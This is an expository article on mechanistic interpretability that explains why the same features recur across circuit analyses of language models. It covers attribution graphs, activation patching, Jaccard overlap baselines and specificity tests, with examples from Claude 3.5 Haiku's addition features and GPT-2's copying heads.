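# Recurring features in circuit analyses of language models: reusable computation and the alternative explanations

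## What it means for a feature to recur, and how recurrence is measured

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study the internal computations of trained neural networks to try to work out which parts produce a given behaviour, and how. In language models, the result is usually a circuit, which is a small part of the model's computational graph that the researchers claim causes some behaviour, such as adding two numbers or naming a country's capital.

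Analyses of different prompts often find the same features, which is called recurrence. A feature may recur because the model reuses one computation wherever it is needed, much as a program calls one function from many places. It can also recur because the prompts share an answer, contain numbers, or follow the same wording, or because the analysis favours features that appear everywhere. We need experiments to tell these explanations apart, and some terms to describe the experiments.

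### The parts of a language model

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit, for how likely it is to come next. In between, each token of the prompt has its own vector of numbers, and layer after layer adds something to that vector. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write one step as

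h(l) = h(l − 1) + a(l) + f(l)

where h(l) is the token's vector after layer l. This running total is the residual stream. The term a(l) comes from the layer's attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. The term f(l) comes from the MLP block (for multilayer perceptron), a bank of thousands of simple units called neurons that works on one token position at a time. Since every part adds its output to the same stream, a head in layer 3 can affect a block in layer 20 directly.

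Researchers can divide a model's computation into coarse units, called components, or fine ones, such as MLP neurons. A component is an attention head or a whole MLP block. Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, has 700 components and 229,376 MLP neurons. Neither unit is very satisfactory. A whole block contributes to many unrelated tasks, and a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons and so spread each concept over many neurons.

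Features are an attempt to get round this. A feature is a direction or learned unit inside the model that is active on some inputs and that researchers read as standing for something. To find features they train a second, auxiliary network. One kind, the sparse autoencoder, takes an activation vector h from one place in the model, expands it into a much longer list z, and rebuilds h from that list:

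z = f(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training penalises bad reconstructions and lists with many non-zero entries. Each entry of z is one feature. The list is often at least 32 times as long as h (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025, *circuit-tracer*), but only a few entries are active at once. A transcoder has the same form, but it predicts the output of an MLP block from the block's input, so its features stand in for a step of computation. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also contribute to the outputs of later MLP blocks. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained 30 million such features for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, and about 235 of them were active on an average token.

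Researchers have to judge what a feature represents, using the texts on which it is most active and the output tokens it makes more likely. Sometimes the output tokens are more informative, as with an output-promoting feature, whose main effect is to raise the probability of certain output tokens, however the model arrived at the answer. For example, in a prompt that called for the acronym DAG, Ameisen and colleagues found a "say DAG" feature late in the model.

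### A graph for one prompt

An attribution graph shows, for a single prompt, which features influenced which others and the output. To build one for the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Ameisen and colleagues ran Haiku on it and recorded which features were active at which token. They then replaced the MLP blocks with these features and added an error term for what the transcoder did not reconstruct, so that the substitute's output matched the model's exactly on this prompt. Finally, they froze the attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) and the scaling factors at their values from that run.

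The freezing makes the arithmetic simple. The input to any feature is now a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes, and the contribution of a source s to a target t is

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is how active the source is and w(s→t) is the weight of all the frozen paths between them. These contributions are the edges of the graph. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the candidate outputs.

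The raw graph can have millions of edges, so it needs pruning. For each node, the algorithm adds up its influence on the output along all direct and indirect paths, then keeps the most influential nodes until they account for about 80% of the total. It then prunes the edges in a similar way. Typically a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500 remain. Ameisen and colleagues describe the thresholds as arbitrary, so a feature can be missing from a graph because it fell just below the cutoff.

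One of the remaining features for 36 + 59 is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and it makes outputs ending in 5 more likely. Ameisen and colleagues call it a lookup-table feature because it behaves like one cell of a memorised addition table.

The graph describes the substitute, which may reach the same output as the model by a different route, so each graph is a hypothesis that needs testing on the model itself. Each graph also covers only one prompt. In a joint review by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other groups, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe such graphs as "execution traces", which can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but cannot directly show how it computes x + y. Recurrence is therefore a claim about many graphs, and establishing it requires building graphs for other prompts and checking whether the feature appears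 in them.

### Ablation and patching

The simplest way to test a unit is ablation, which sets the unit's contribution to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and measures how much worse the model does. If the contribution is never zero in normal operation, the drop in performance partly reflects putting the model in a state that training never produced. Using the average can cause the same problem. For example, if a unit's activations lie around a circle, their mean is at the centre, where no activations occur.

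Activation patching replaces a unit's activation in a target prompt with its activation from a donor prompt and measures the change in output. The procedure takes three runs. Rai and colleagues use a pair of prompts about capitals.

1. Clean run. The model reads "The capital city of France is" and predicts Paris. The researcher stores the activation of every unit.
2. Corrupted run. The model reads "The capital city of Italy is" and predicts Rome. The researcher stores these activations too.
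3. Patched run. The model reads the French prompt again, but at one chosen unit the researcher overwrites the activation with the stored Italian one. Everything downstream then runs as usual.

The researcher now needs to choose a readout, the output tokens whose logits will be compared, here Paris and Rome. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logit of Paris is 4 higher than that of Rome in the clean run and 3 lower in the corrupted run. If Paris leads by 1 in the patched run, the patch has moved the output 3 of the 7 points towards Rome, and the unit evidently carries some of the information about which country the prompt names. Rai and colleagues recommend using the difference in logits rather than the logit of Paris alone, because the effect of a unit that raises the logits of both cities then cancels out. This patch tests whether the answer depends on the unit. The researcher can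 also patch the French activation into the Italian prompt to test whether the unit is enough to restore the answer.

The result of patching depends on the choice of prompt pair. The two prompts here share the template "The capital city of … is" and differ only in the country. A unit that responds only to the template has the same activation in both runs, so patching it changes nothing and it looks irrelevant. Yet ablating the same unit may make the model fail completely. The two methods can therefore disagree about a unit without either being wrong.

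Patching every unit in turn is slow. Llama-3.2-3B would need 700 patched runs per prompt pair for its components, and 229,376 for its neurons. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from two forward passes and one backward pass. For a unit c, with clean prompt x and corrupted prompt x′, the estimate is

ê(c) = (a_c(x′) − a_c(x)) · ∂L(x)/∂a_c

The bracket is how far the patch would move the unit's activation, and the gradient is how steeply the measured output L changes with that activation. Multiplying them assumes that the slope is constant over that distance. This fails when the model's confidence in its answer is so high that the slope at the clean prompt is nearly zero, because an important unit can then score close to zero. EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) instead averages the gradient over several points on the straight line between the two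 prompts' embeddings. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used five points and took the top-scoring 1% to 30% of units on each prompt as that prompt's circuit. For a whole task, they kept the units that appeared in at least a chosen share of the prompts' circuits, most often half.

### Overlap and its chance level

The standard measure of recurrence between two circuits is the Jaccard index, which is the number of units found in both divided by the number found in at least one.

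J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with nothing in common. To read a value in between, one has to know what chance would give. Suppose each circuit holds a random share p of all units. A given unit is in both with probability p², and in at least one with probability 2p − p². Dividing gives an expected index of about

p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

which is 0.005 when p is 1% and 0.053 when p is 10%. In Llama-3.2-3B, two random circuits of 70 components each would have about 7 in common out of 133.

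Published overlaps are much higher than this. In Li and Subramani's experiments, the EAP-IG component circuits of two different tasks had an average index of 0.56 at the 10% level, even though the tasks were as different as addition and multiple-choice science questions. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of models that grade text, reports that in one model, any two of its grading tasks share about half their components or more. It treats such overlap as established evidence of shared computation.

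The formula p / (2 − p) assumes that every unit is equally likely to be included in a circuit, but some units are included on nearly every prompt. Li and Subramani found 17 components in Llama-3.2-3B that belonged to the circuits of all six of their tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, which carries no information about any task. If two circuits of 70 components both contain those 17, and the other 53 in each are drawn at random, the expected index rises from 0.053 to about 0.18.

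Gemma-2-2B, a starker case, has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks. Its EAP-IG circuits have about 24 components, almost all of them MLP blocks. Two random draws of 24 from those 26 blocks would have an expected index of 0.86. Li and Subramani report that the shared part made up 83% of the combined circuits in one version of the model and 88% in the other. So although the overlap is about sixteen times what random draws from all 234 components would give, it is also about what we would expect if the two tasks had nothing in common beyond needing MLP blocks. The blocks may well be doing something important, but the index cannot be used to tell whether they do the same thing in both tasks.

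A better baseline includes the ubiquitous units on both sides of the comparison. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) took the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, measured the overlap between every pair of tasks, and compared pairs within a domain to pairs across domains. It then repeated the comparison 10,000 times with randomly shuffled domain labels. A neuron that ranks high on every task raises all the overlaps alike, so it favors neither kind of pair. Mismatched pairs can also control for such units. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), a study of backdoors in language models, attention heads tied to a trigger in one language overlapped with the heads for that same language at 0.18 to 0.43, against a shuffled baseline near zero. But the French trigger's heads also overlapped well above that baseline with the heads for German. The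 gap between the French–French and French–German overlaps is therefore more informative than the gap between French–French and the shuffled baseline, and it is smaller.

The overlap index should also be compared with the values found for variants of the same task, rather than with 1. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for such variants using the top 5% of edges (connections between units), and found average values from 0.30 to 0.66, where chance is 0.026. A value of 0.5 between two different tasks is therefore about as high as the value between two versions of one task often is.

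Overlap only counts units, while other measures assess what the units do. Faithfulness is how much of the model's behaviour remains when only the circuit is left intact. Researchers can also test one task's circuit on another task, and *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) found that these cross-task scores showed the differences between tasks more clearly than overlap did. Necessity is the extra damage from ablating a circuit compared with ablating random units matched in number and type. Specificity is how much more ablating a task's circuit harms that task than it harms others.

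### Five explanations for one feature

A researcher might build graphs for several prompts, including 36 + 59, and find the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" in most of the graphs. This finding could have at least five explanations.

- Reusable addition: the feature carries out one operation, combining a final 6 with a final 9, and the model uses it wherever a task needs that sum, whatever the wording.
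- An answer feature: the feature promotes outputs ending in 5, and would be as active for 100 − 5, where there is no 6 or 9 to add.
- A number feature: the feature responds to numbers ending in 6 and 9, and would be active on 36 × 59 or on a list of house numbers.
- A template feature: the feature responds to "calc:" followed by two numbers and an equals sign, and would vanish if the same sum came up in a sentence about apples.
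- A selection effect: the recurrence comes from how the researcher chose the prompts, features or thresholds, for example by trying only sums of this type or by keeping only the features that turned up in most graphs.

More than one of these can be true of the same feature. A cell in an addition table has to pass its result on, and this one does so partly by raising the outputs that end in 5. Even a feature that really adds will therefore look something like an answer feature.

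## The case for reusable computation, and the test of specificity

Of the five explanations, reuse would make circuit research the most useful. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) point out in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* that if a model had separate machinery for every task, a circuit for each task would leave researchers no better off than having the whole model. But if the model reuses a small set of operations, what researchers learn about an operation on one prompt also holds on others. There is some reason to expect reuse. Invoices, timetables and homework all require adding 6 and 9, and a model that learned this sum separately for each would presumably need many more units than one that learned it once.

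### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The lookup-table feature that Ameisen and colleagues found in the graph for 36 + 59 is a good candidate for such an operation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines the same feature in other kinds of text.

To add 36 and 59, Haiku works out the last digit and the rough size of the answer in parallel, rather than adding column by column and carrying the one. For the last digit, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate the lookup-table feature, which activates a feature for sums that end in 5. For the size, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. Combining the two gives 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

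It may not be obvious why the model needs a lookup step at all. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active when the total passes a threshold. Suppose one feature had to detect, directly from two numbers a and b, that they sum to 5. Its total input would be g(a) + h(b), where g and h are whatever each number contributes. But

[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)]

Suppose a feature adds a contribution from each number and is active when the total passes a threshold. If it is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active on at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs of sums use the same four contributions. But neither 1 + 3 nor 2 + 4 equals 5. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that there has to be a step between copying in the two numbers and representing their sum. The lookup-table features provide this step. Each responds to one combination, and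 a later feature collects all the combinations that give the same result.

A lookup-table feature should therefore behave differently from an answer feature, even on plain sums. To see what each feature responds to, Lindsey and colleagues ran all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with a and b from 0 to 99. The lookup-table feature is active when one number ends in 6 and the other ends in 9, in either order. An answer feature for sums ending in 5 would also be active on 47 + 38.

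Ameisen and colleagues also intervened on Haiku itself, setting groups of features to the negative of their normal activation, which is a stronger intervention than ablation. When they suppressed the "ends in 6" features, the features for the last digit became inactive, those for the size stayed mostly intact, and Haiku confidently answered 98. Adding 9 to itself in the last place would explain that answer, but adding 6 to itself does not explain the result of suppressing "ends in 9", which was 91 rather than 92. Suppressing the lookup-table feature spread the model's answers over a range of about 5. These results show that the two parallel computations are largely separate and that the lookup-table feature helps fix the last digit, but they do not fully explain how the model answers when some of these features are suppressed.

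### The same feature in a journal citation

All of those prompts were sums in one format, so they cannot show reuse. Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku the question in a chat message that requested a one-word answer, and the graph contained the same input, lookup-table and sum features. They then looked at ordinary texts on which the lookup-table feature was active, and these often contained a hidden sum.

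- In a table of astronomical measurements, each period lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the current one had begun at minute 6. The next number was the minute at which it ended, 45.
- In a table of monthly costs, the column rose by about $9,000 a month and had reached $26,880. The next entry began with 35.
- In a citation to the journal *Polymer*, the volume number was 36 and the next item was the year. The journal dates from 1960, so its volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995.

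The graph for the citation contained five features that Lindsey and colleagues recognised from plain sums. It also contained features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the feature supplies the last digit of a sum.

The citation is hard to explain without some form of addition. It has no "calc:" and no equals sign, so a feature tied to that template would not be active. The model has to supply the number 1959 from information about the journal learned in training. Because 1959 does not appear in the text, a feature that only registered the last digits of written numbers could not respond to it.

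The correct continuation involves a final 5 in all three texts, as an answer feature would require. A sum inside a larger calculation is more informative. Haiku correctly completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, and the graph contains features for 4 + 5. By default these features promote the output 9, which would be wrong here. But when other features indicate that there is more to calculate, the 4 + 5 features also feed the multiplication, so they contribute to an answer other than 9. This evidence comes only from an attribution graph.

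Operations other than addition may carry over in the same way. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. When they replaced the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the appropriate language each time, though they had to raise the synonym features to six times their natural activation. Of the 27 features in the language-independent parts of the graphs, 20 were active on all three prompts but only 10 survived pruning in all three graphs, so a count based on pruned graphs would have missed half of the recurring features.

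It is harder to say how general the addition result is. Lindsey and colleagues started from texts on which the feature was already active. This shows that the feature appears in many places that call for 6 + 9, but not how many such places lack it. Outside plain arithmetic, they intervened on the citation but not on the two tables. They also stress that their case studies are successes, and that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

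### Copying heads in GPT-2

The case for reuse is older than attribution graphs. In 2023, Merullo and colleagues compared how GPT-2 Medium, a small model from OpenAI, performs two tasks, treating attention heads as the units of analysis. In the first task, indirect object identification, the model reads that Matthew and Robert had fun at school, then "Robert gave a ring to", and should continue with "Matthew". In the second, Colored Objects, the model reads a list of three things on a table, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and must give the colour of one of them.

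They found the circuits with path patching, a refinement of activation patching that lets a change reach only a chosen destination, such as the final logits or one later head. Choosing the logits as the destination shows which heads affect the answer directly. The researcher then repeats the procedure to find the heads that affect those heads, working backwards through the model.

In indirect object identification, some heads detect that "Robert" occurs twice. They pass this on to inhibition heads, which steer later heads away from the repeated name. Mover heads then copy the name they attend to, which is now Matthew. In Colored Objects, largely the same heads detect that "pencil" occurs twice. Content-gatherer heads pass on which object the question is about, and mover heads copy its colour. Of the 32 heads in the two circuits combined, 25 belong to both, or 78%. The other seven are three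 inhibition heads and one negative mover head, which matter only for the names, and three content-gatherer heads, which matter only for the colours. (A negative mover head lowers the score of whatever it attends to.)

Merullo and colleagues improved the model's accuracy by intervening on the missing heads. GPT-2 Medium originally got only 49.6% of the Colored Objects questions right, though it always named one of the three colours on the table. The inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the colours, including the correct one. Forcing the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours raised accuracy to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. Redirecting only the inhibition heads gave 81.5%, and redirecting only the negative mover head gave 78.1%.

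Some of this improvement is unsurprising. The researchers used the correct answers to decide where the heads should attend, and a head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to will help if it is pointed at the wrong colours. The effect of the inhibition heads is more interesting because most of it passes through other heads. When the researchers redirected the inhibition heads, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the correct answer. This is what the circuit for names predicts. The link between inhibition heads and mover heads therefore works in a task where the model does not normally make good use of it.

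Merullo and colleagues also looked at tasks that should need different machinery. In the Greater Than task, the model has to complete "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" with digits that give a later year. Only 4 of the 18 components in that circuit also belonged to the Colored Objects circuit, and 3 to the circuit for names. In the circuit for naming a country's capital, 4 of the 16 components belonged to both of those circuits. All four were mover heads, as the researchers had expected, since the model still has to bring the answer to the end of the prompt. So circuits for different tasks don't always overlap heavily, at least with this method and this model.

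But the researchers already knew Colored Objects well from other work and picked it because its strategy looked similar to the one for names, so the two main tasks were not a random pair. The overlap also shrank in larger models. Of the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task, the two tasks shared five in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Several of the XL heads that mattered for names still acted as mover heads on Colored Objects. A larger model may therefore repeat an operation in several places, in which case the operation recurs across tasks even though the individual head does not.

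Later work found similar patterns. Li and Subramani report that Lan, Torr and Barez (2024) found a sub-circuit shared by related sequence-continuation tasks, and that Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) found overlapping circuits for similar string operations and could combine these circuits to perform more complex operations.

### When every task needs the same part

Li and Subramani object that, in these studies, two tasks may overlap because they use the same algorithm or because they both depend on a part that every task needs. A toaster and a radio both stop working without the fuse box, but they work in different ways. Showing that a part is necessary for both tasks does not distinguish these explanations, so Li and Subramani also measured specificity.

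The six tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and two sets of science exam questions, one easy and one hard. The five models came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, and each had at most about 4 billion parameters. For each task, the researchers extracted circuits from 1,000 examples and measured accuracy on 200 others.

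Let C_i be the circuit for example i, and S_P the task circuit, made up of the units in at least a share P of the n example circuits. The consistency of the task circuit is

Reuse@P = (1/n) Σ_i |S_P ∩ C_i| / |C_i|

This is the average share of an example's circuit that comes from the task circuit. Necessity, with the matched random units as the control, is

necessity = [acc(control ablated) − acc(S_P ablated)] / acc(nothing ablated)

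For specificity, let Δ(A, B) be the accuracy lost on task A when the researcher ablates the circuit of task B. Then

specificity gap of A = Δ(A, A) − average of Δ(A, B) over the other tasks B

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets 90% of sums right. Its accuracy falls to 80% if a researcher ablates random units, and to 20% if they ablate the addition circuit instead. Necessity is then (80 − 20) / 90, or about 0.67. If ablating the other tasks' circuits leaves addition at 25% on average, those ablations lower accuracy by 65 points, only 5 fewer than the 70 lost by ablating the addition circuit, so that circuit is necessary for addition but hardly specific to it.

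The results below are for the top 10% of units on each example and P = 50%. RelP (relevance patching) is an alternative to EAP-IG that multiplies the same difference in activation by a modified gradient. Reuse is a median over models and tasks, and the other columns are means.

| Units | Scoring method | Reuse@50% | Necessity | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
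| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

The EAP-IG component circuits recur on nearly every example of a task, and ablating them substantially harms performance on it. They would meet the usual standards for task circuits, but ablating a different task's circuit harms performance almost as much. The neuron circuits are much more specific, but only a small part of each example's circuit recurs across the task. Li and Subramani found the same pattern when they replaced activations with averages instead of zeros.

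The near-zero gap for components is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, because the ablations cover so much of the model. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuit for an addition prompt contained all 28 of the model's MLP blocks, and circuits for the other tasks contained between 17 and 22 of them on average. Ablating most of a model's MLP blocks would probably harm every task, even if some smaller part were specialised. The random control is also a problem in Gemma-2-2B, where the addition circuit contains 24 of the 26 MLP blocks and leaves only two from which to draw a matching set.

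A finer experiment by Li and Subramani avoids some of these problems. They kept only components that appeared in the circuit of every example. For each pair of tasks, they separated the components shared by both circuits from those exclusive to one, and ablated each group alone. Ablating the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. For the other five tasks, ablating a task's exclusive components harmed other tasks about as much as their own, or more. Ablating the components exclusive to addition removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. Addition therefore needs something much more than the other tasks do, and this is detectable even with units as coarse as whole blocks and heads.

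### What recurs among features

The Haiku case is about features, so the closest comparison is an experiment that Li and Subramani ran on Gemma-2-2B. They used a public set of sparse autoencoders with 425,984 features, trained on the residual stream after each layer. Features behaved much like neurons. Their average Reuse@50% was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons and at least 91% on every task for components. The average specificity gap was 28.3% of baseline accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons, while components had no gap. Feature circuits averaged 226 units, about a tenth of the 2,242 in neuron circuits.

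Addition was again unusual, with a Reuse@50% of 41% for features and only 4% for neurons. Ablating the features in its task circuit reduced the model's accuracy on sums to zero. The features that recur across sums are therefore important for addition, which supports the case for reuse within the task.

In indirect object identification, recurrence was a poor guide to which features mattered for the task. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100%, but ablating the top 10% of features for each example cut the probability of the correct name by a factor of more than 100,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features encode the prompt template, while the features that pick out the right name differ from one example to the next.

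However, low reuse across the examples of a task does not count against reusable computation. If last digits are random, only 2 sums in 100 pair a 6 with a 9. The lookup-table feature for that pair could perform the same computation in all of those sums, and in journal citations, yet fall far below a 50% threshold. Reuse@P identifies what most examples of a task have in common, which might be a general step, the answer format or the template. Such a measure would probably miss the feature in Haiku, which recurs wherever those two digits are added, whatever the task.

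The circuits also depend heavily on how researchers score the units. Changing the scoring method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. For the same task, the component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an average Jaccard index of only 0.23, compared with 0.56 for the EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks. Overlap between tasks was lower with RelP, at about 0.38.

### Whether general machinery counts as reuse

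Li and Subramani themselves offer a reply to the objection. If a model develops parts that support many kinds of behaviour, those parts are reusable computation, and they may help explain why models generalise. In-context learning, where a model picks up a pattern from its prompt, plausibly works because the model can apply the same steps of retrieving and combining information to new material. On this view, researchers were wrong to expect each task to have its own circuit, and they should study the common part for its own sake.

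One of the 17 components common to all six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B, an attention head in layer 15, fits this description. When the model is about to answer, this head attends mostly to the body of the prompt. It puts 34% of its attention on the digits in sums, 47% on the truth values in logic problems, and 47% on the names in indirect object identification. The head may fetch whatever tokens matter for the task. But attention patterns only show where a head takes information from, and Li and Subramani looked at just 16 prompts per task. They leave the 14 MLP blocks in the common set for future work.

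The reply is weakest for those blocks. A whole block can recur because it contains one operation that every task uses, or because it contains many unrelated operations and each task uses a different one. Only the first would be the kind of reuse that matters for the Haiku feature. Specificity can still help distinguish the two if the researcher chooses tasks by the operation they need. For example, a researcher could ablate a unit and then test the model on plain sums, the year of a journal volume, and the capital of a country.

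| What the unit does | Plain sums | Year of a journal volume | Capital of a country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves plain sums only | Harmed | Spared | Spared |
| Adds wherever addition comes up | Harmed | Harmed | Spared |
| Supports every task | Harmed | Harmed | Harmed |

Li and Subramani compared tasks that mostly share no operation, which is a good way to detect components that support every task. They showed that a component can recur reliably and matter causally without revealing anything about how a particular task works. Because only one of their six tasks is addition, their gap could not distinguish an addition circuit used for a single task from one reused across tasks. They also did not test cross-layer transcoder features, which Lindsey and colleagues used, or any model above 4 billion parameters.

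Lindsey and colleagues have the more direct evidence of reuse. The same feature takes part in plain sums and in dating a citation, and swapping it changes the year as arithmetic predicts. We would not expect a general-purpose component to change 1995 to 1998 so precisely. Still, a precise effect on one citation does not establish that the feature has no effect on unrelated tasks. Testing that would require suppressing it on prompts without addition, such as the one about a country's capital.

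## Features that carry the answer or its format

For any prompt, a model has to finish by raising the probability of some token. If two prompts call for the same token, or the same kind of token, the parts of the model that raise its probability will probably appear in both circuits, even if the model reached the two answers in completely different ways.

Output-promoting features are likely to be common in published circuits because they have the most direct effect on the answer's logits. Researchers usually judge a unit by its effect on those logits, and attribution graphs keep the nodes that influence them most. Some of these features are narrow, like the "say DAG" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Others may promote a whole class of tokens, such as numbers, capital cities, the letters of a multiple-choice question, or "yes" and "no".

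### Projecting a feature onto the vocabulary

The simplest way to find output-promoting features is to work out which tokens each feature promotes. The model has a stored vector u_w for every token w in its vocabulary. Leaving aside a final rescaling, the logit of w is the dot product of u_w with the last residual-stream vector. Because the residual stream is a running total, the logit is also a sum. A feature with activation a that writes in direction d directly contributes

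a (u_w · d)

Researchers calculate u_w · d for every token and look at the tokens with the highest values. If these are all capital cities, the feature probably promotes capital cities.

For a choice between two answers, what matters is the difference. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, score each attention head by

s = v · (u_yes − u_no)

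where v is what the head writes at the last token of the prompt. A head that raises "yes" by 3 and "no" by 1 scores 2, while a head that raises both by 5 scores 0. The second head may well matter for the format of the answer, but this score cannot detect it.

Some units seem to carry the format of the answer. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of multiple-choice questions, reports that MLP blocks raise the logits of all the option letters about equally. The preference for one letter comes mostly from attention heads. Only one to four of the 32 heads in each layer noticeably promote any letter, and some of these favour a particular one. A researcher who compares only the logits of A and B would find those heads but miss the MLP blocks, which help make the answer a letter.

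The projection shows only a feature's direct effect on the logits, which is a serious limitation in earlier layers because a feature in layer 5, for example, can also affect the output through every later head and block. A feature for Texas can help produce "Austin" by activating later features that promote "Austin", while its own projection might give words related to Texas or nothing recognisable. The projection can also make a feature look more like an answer feature than it is. Haiku's features for 4 + 5, for instance, promote 9 by default but can also feed a larger calculation.

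The projection is approximate even late in the model, because the final rescaling and any remaining layers are not linear. Li and colleagues sampled 500 sets of heads in each of four conditions and compared the sum of each set's projections with the effect of ablating that set. The correlations were between 0.84 and 0.92, but Li and colleagues measured the heads at the last token, where we expect the projection to work best.

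### Features that are active just before a word

Researchers can also look at where a feature is active. A feature that promotes a word should be active just before that word, regardless of the rest of the sentence. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) use this idea to sort the features in attribution graphs of Gemma-2-2B. They start from a prompt such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", have a language model write four or five short probe prompts about the concepts in it, and record how active each feature is on every token of the probes.

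Birardi and Paulo label one feature in layer 20 "Say (capital)". It was most active on "is" in the original prompt, but in a probe that ended "for a state is the capital city", it was more than twice as active on "the" as on "is", which is evidence against it being a detector for "is". It was also fairly active on the "is" before "Austin" in another probe, so it may not be specific to the word "capital".

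The rule labels a feature "Say X" if nearly all its peaks fall on function words such as "is" and "the", it is much less active on content words, and it is in layer 7 or later. X is then the nearest suitable content word within seven tokens. Because the rule includes the layer cutoff, it cannot be used as evidence that these features occur only later in the model. It also does not include a test of how the feature affects the output.

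Birardi and Paulo tested the stability of the features on 97 entities from four domains, covering US state capitals, book authors, company founders and painters. For each entity, they generated five differently worded prompts with the same answer. The activation patterns of individual features had a stability above 0.90 in every domain, and the token on which a feature was most active agreed 85% to 98% of the time.

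The features' stability across phrasings shows that they do not depend on one exact wording, but it cannot show whether they represent Texas or only promote "Austin". The answer to all five prompts about Dallas is "Austin", so either kind of feature should be active on all of them.

Birardi and Paulo also report Jaccard indices of 0.29 to 0.47 between sets of features, which they describe as overlap across phrasings. However, the figure for US capitals comes from 1,225 pairs, exactly the number that 50 different entities can form (50 × 49 / 2), and the counts in the other domains fit the same pattern. The indices therefore seem to compare different entities, such as Dallas and Oakland, which have different answers. If so, they are more informative here. For US capitals, the overlap fell from 0.54 in early layers to 0.29 in late ones, and it was also lower in late layers in the other three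 domains. We would expect this if many late features were tied to a particular answer.

Some "Say X" features recur even when the answer changes. The graphs for Dallas and Oakland shared 148 labelled features, of which 119 had the same label in both graphs and 29 did not. Fifteen of the 29 changed from "Say (Austin)" to "Say (Sacramento)". A feature that promoted only "Austin" could not be useful in both graphs. Since the label comes from a nearby content word, a more natural reading is that these features promote capital cities in general, or are active wherever an answer is due, and that other features determine the city. The Dallas–Oakland pair has unusually high overlap, but across all pairs of US entities, about 16% of shared features changed their label to fit the new entity.

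### What swapping entities adds

To test whether the labelled features affect the answer, Birardi and Paulo tried to change one answer into another. In one swap, they gave the model a prompt about the capital of the state containing Fort Wayne, which is Indianapolis. They suppressed the features for Indiana and its capital, and amplified features from the graph for a city in Minnesota. The model's answer changed to "St", the beginning of "St. Paul".

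They compared the labelled features with two controls. One was a random set with the same number of features in each layer. The other was a set of the most influential features in the graph, chosen regardless of label and with the same total influence as the labelled set. The table gives the share of swaps that produced the intended answer.

| Domain | Labelled features | Random features | Most influential features |
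|---|---|---|---|
| US capitals | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Books | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Products | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Paintings | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The first column is generous, because it takes the best of seven combinations of features for each pair and includes a search for the best strength. With all the labelled features and one fixed strength, the rate for US capitals was 31.4%, against 4.6% for random features. (It is odd that random features did worse after a search than before it, which suggests some difference in scoring, but both figures are far below those for the labelled features.)

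The random sets also show why ablation alone would be a poor test. They removed the original answer in 83% of the US swaps, compared with 93% for the labelled features, and in the other three domains they removed it more often than the labelled features. Almost any large disruption can remove an answer, but producing a particular new one requires features that carry information about it.

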